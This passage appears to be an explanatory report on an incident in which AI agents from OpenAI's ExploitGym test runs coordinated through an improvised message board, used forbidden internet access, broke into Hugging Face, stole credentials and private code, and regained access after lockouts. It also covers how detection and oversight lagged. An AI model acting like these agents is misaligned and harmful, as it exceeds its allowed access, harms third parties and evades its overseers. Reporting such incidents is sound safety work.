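Hugging Face had a different owner, and its own data was at stake. Its security system uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in the signals from its computers. Hugging Face reports that the system flagged the intrusion when it connected several of these signals. The system didn't need access to the agents' messages or reasoning, because the attack left traces on Hugging Face's own machines.

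Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. On 13 July, it locked out the agents that were still active. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to have them locked out of a customer's hacked system that they had been working from. No common authority ordered this quarantine, and Hugging Face could impose it without identifying the attacker. In its 16 July disclosure, the company still described the model behind the attack as unknown.

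The remaining agents found that their credentials no longer worked. One told the board that this line of work was dead, while another mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait. According to OpenAI, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

The quarantine came too late to prevent serious harm. Agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, roughly two days before the lockout. They ran their first command there that afternoon, and within 13 hours they had gained high-level access to several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took more credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

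The attack on Hugging Face was also weaker at the end than at the beginning. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the agents' control shut them down. The drop in activity before 13 July is therefore no evidence that Hugging Face's defences worked, and nobody knows whether the company could have kept out the full group.

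Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Defenders in a decentralized network may have the same problem if they rely on a provider that can't tell them apart from attackers.

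### Why the owner took longer

OpenAI could have read its agents' messages and switched the agents off at any time. It also saw signs of trouble well before Hugging Face did. In late May, a team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. After the alarm of 27 June, responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff decided that the run did not have to stop.

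On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents had caused an outage, OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator access to one of its systems. It took the system offline and fixed the weakness. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They therefore treated the matter as a security fault rather than as agents working together, and the tests resumed two days later. Failing to connect evidence is usually considered a weakness of networks with many owners, but evidently a single owner with all the evidence can also fail to do so.

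OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company had been able to attribute the attack from its own records, but they made the connection on the day they compared them.

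The responsible agents were hard to remove even after they had been identified. OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests on 20 July and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 23 July it reported that all work with the research model's family had ended, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. The agents' work had also outlasted many of them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the system that hosted the board.

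OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and the alarm of 27 June didn't prevent the break-in two weeks later. A second change may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Under that rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the run in June. The rule will also interrupt legitimate work whenever a false alarm takes longer than that to resolve, and OpenAI has not reported how often this happens.
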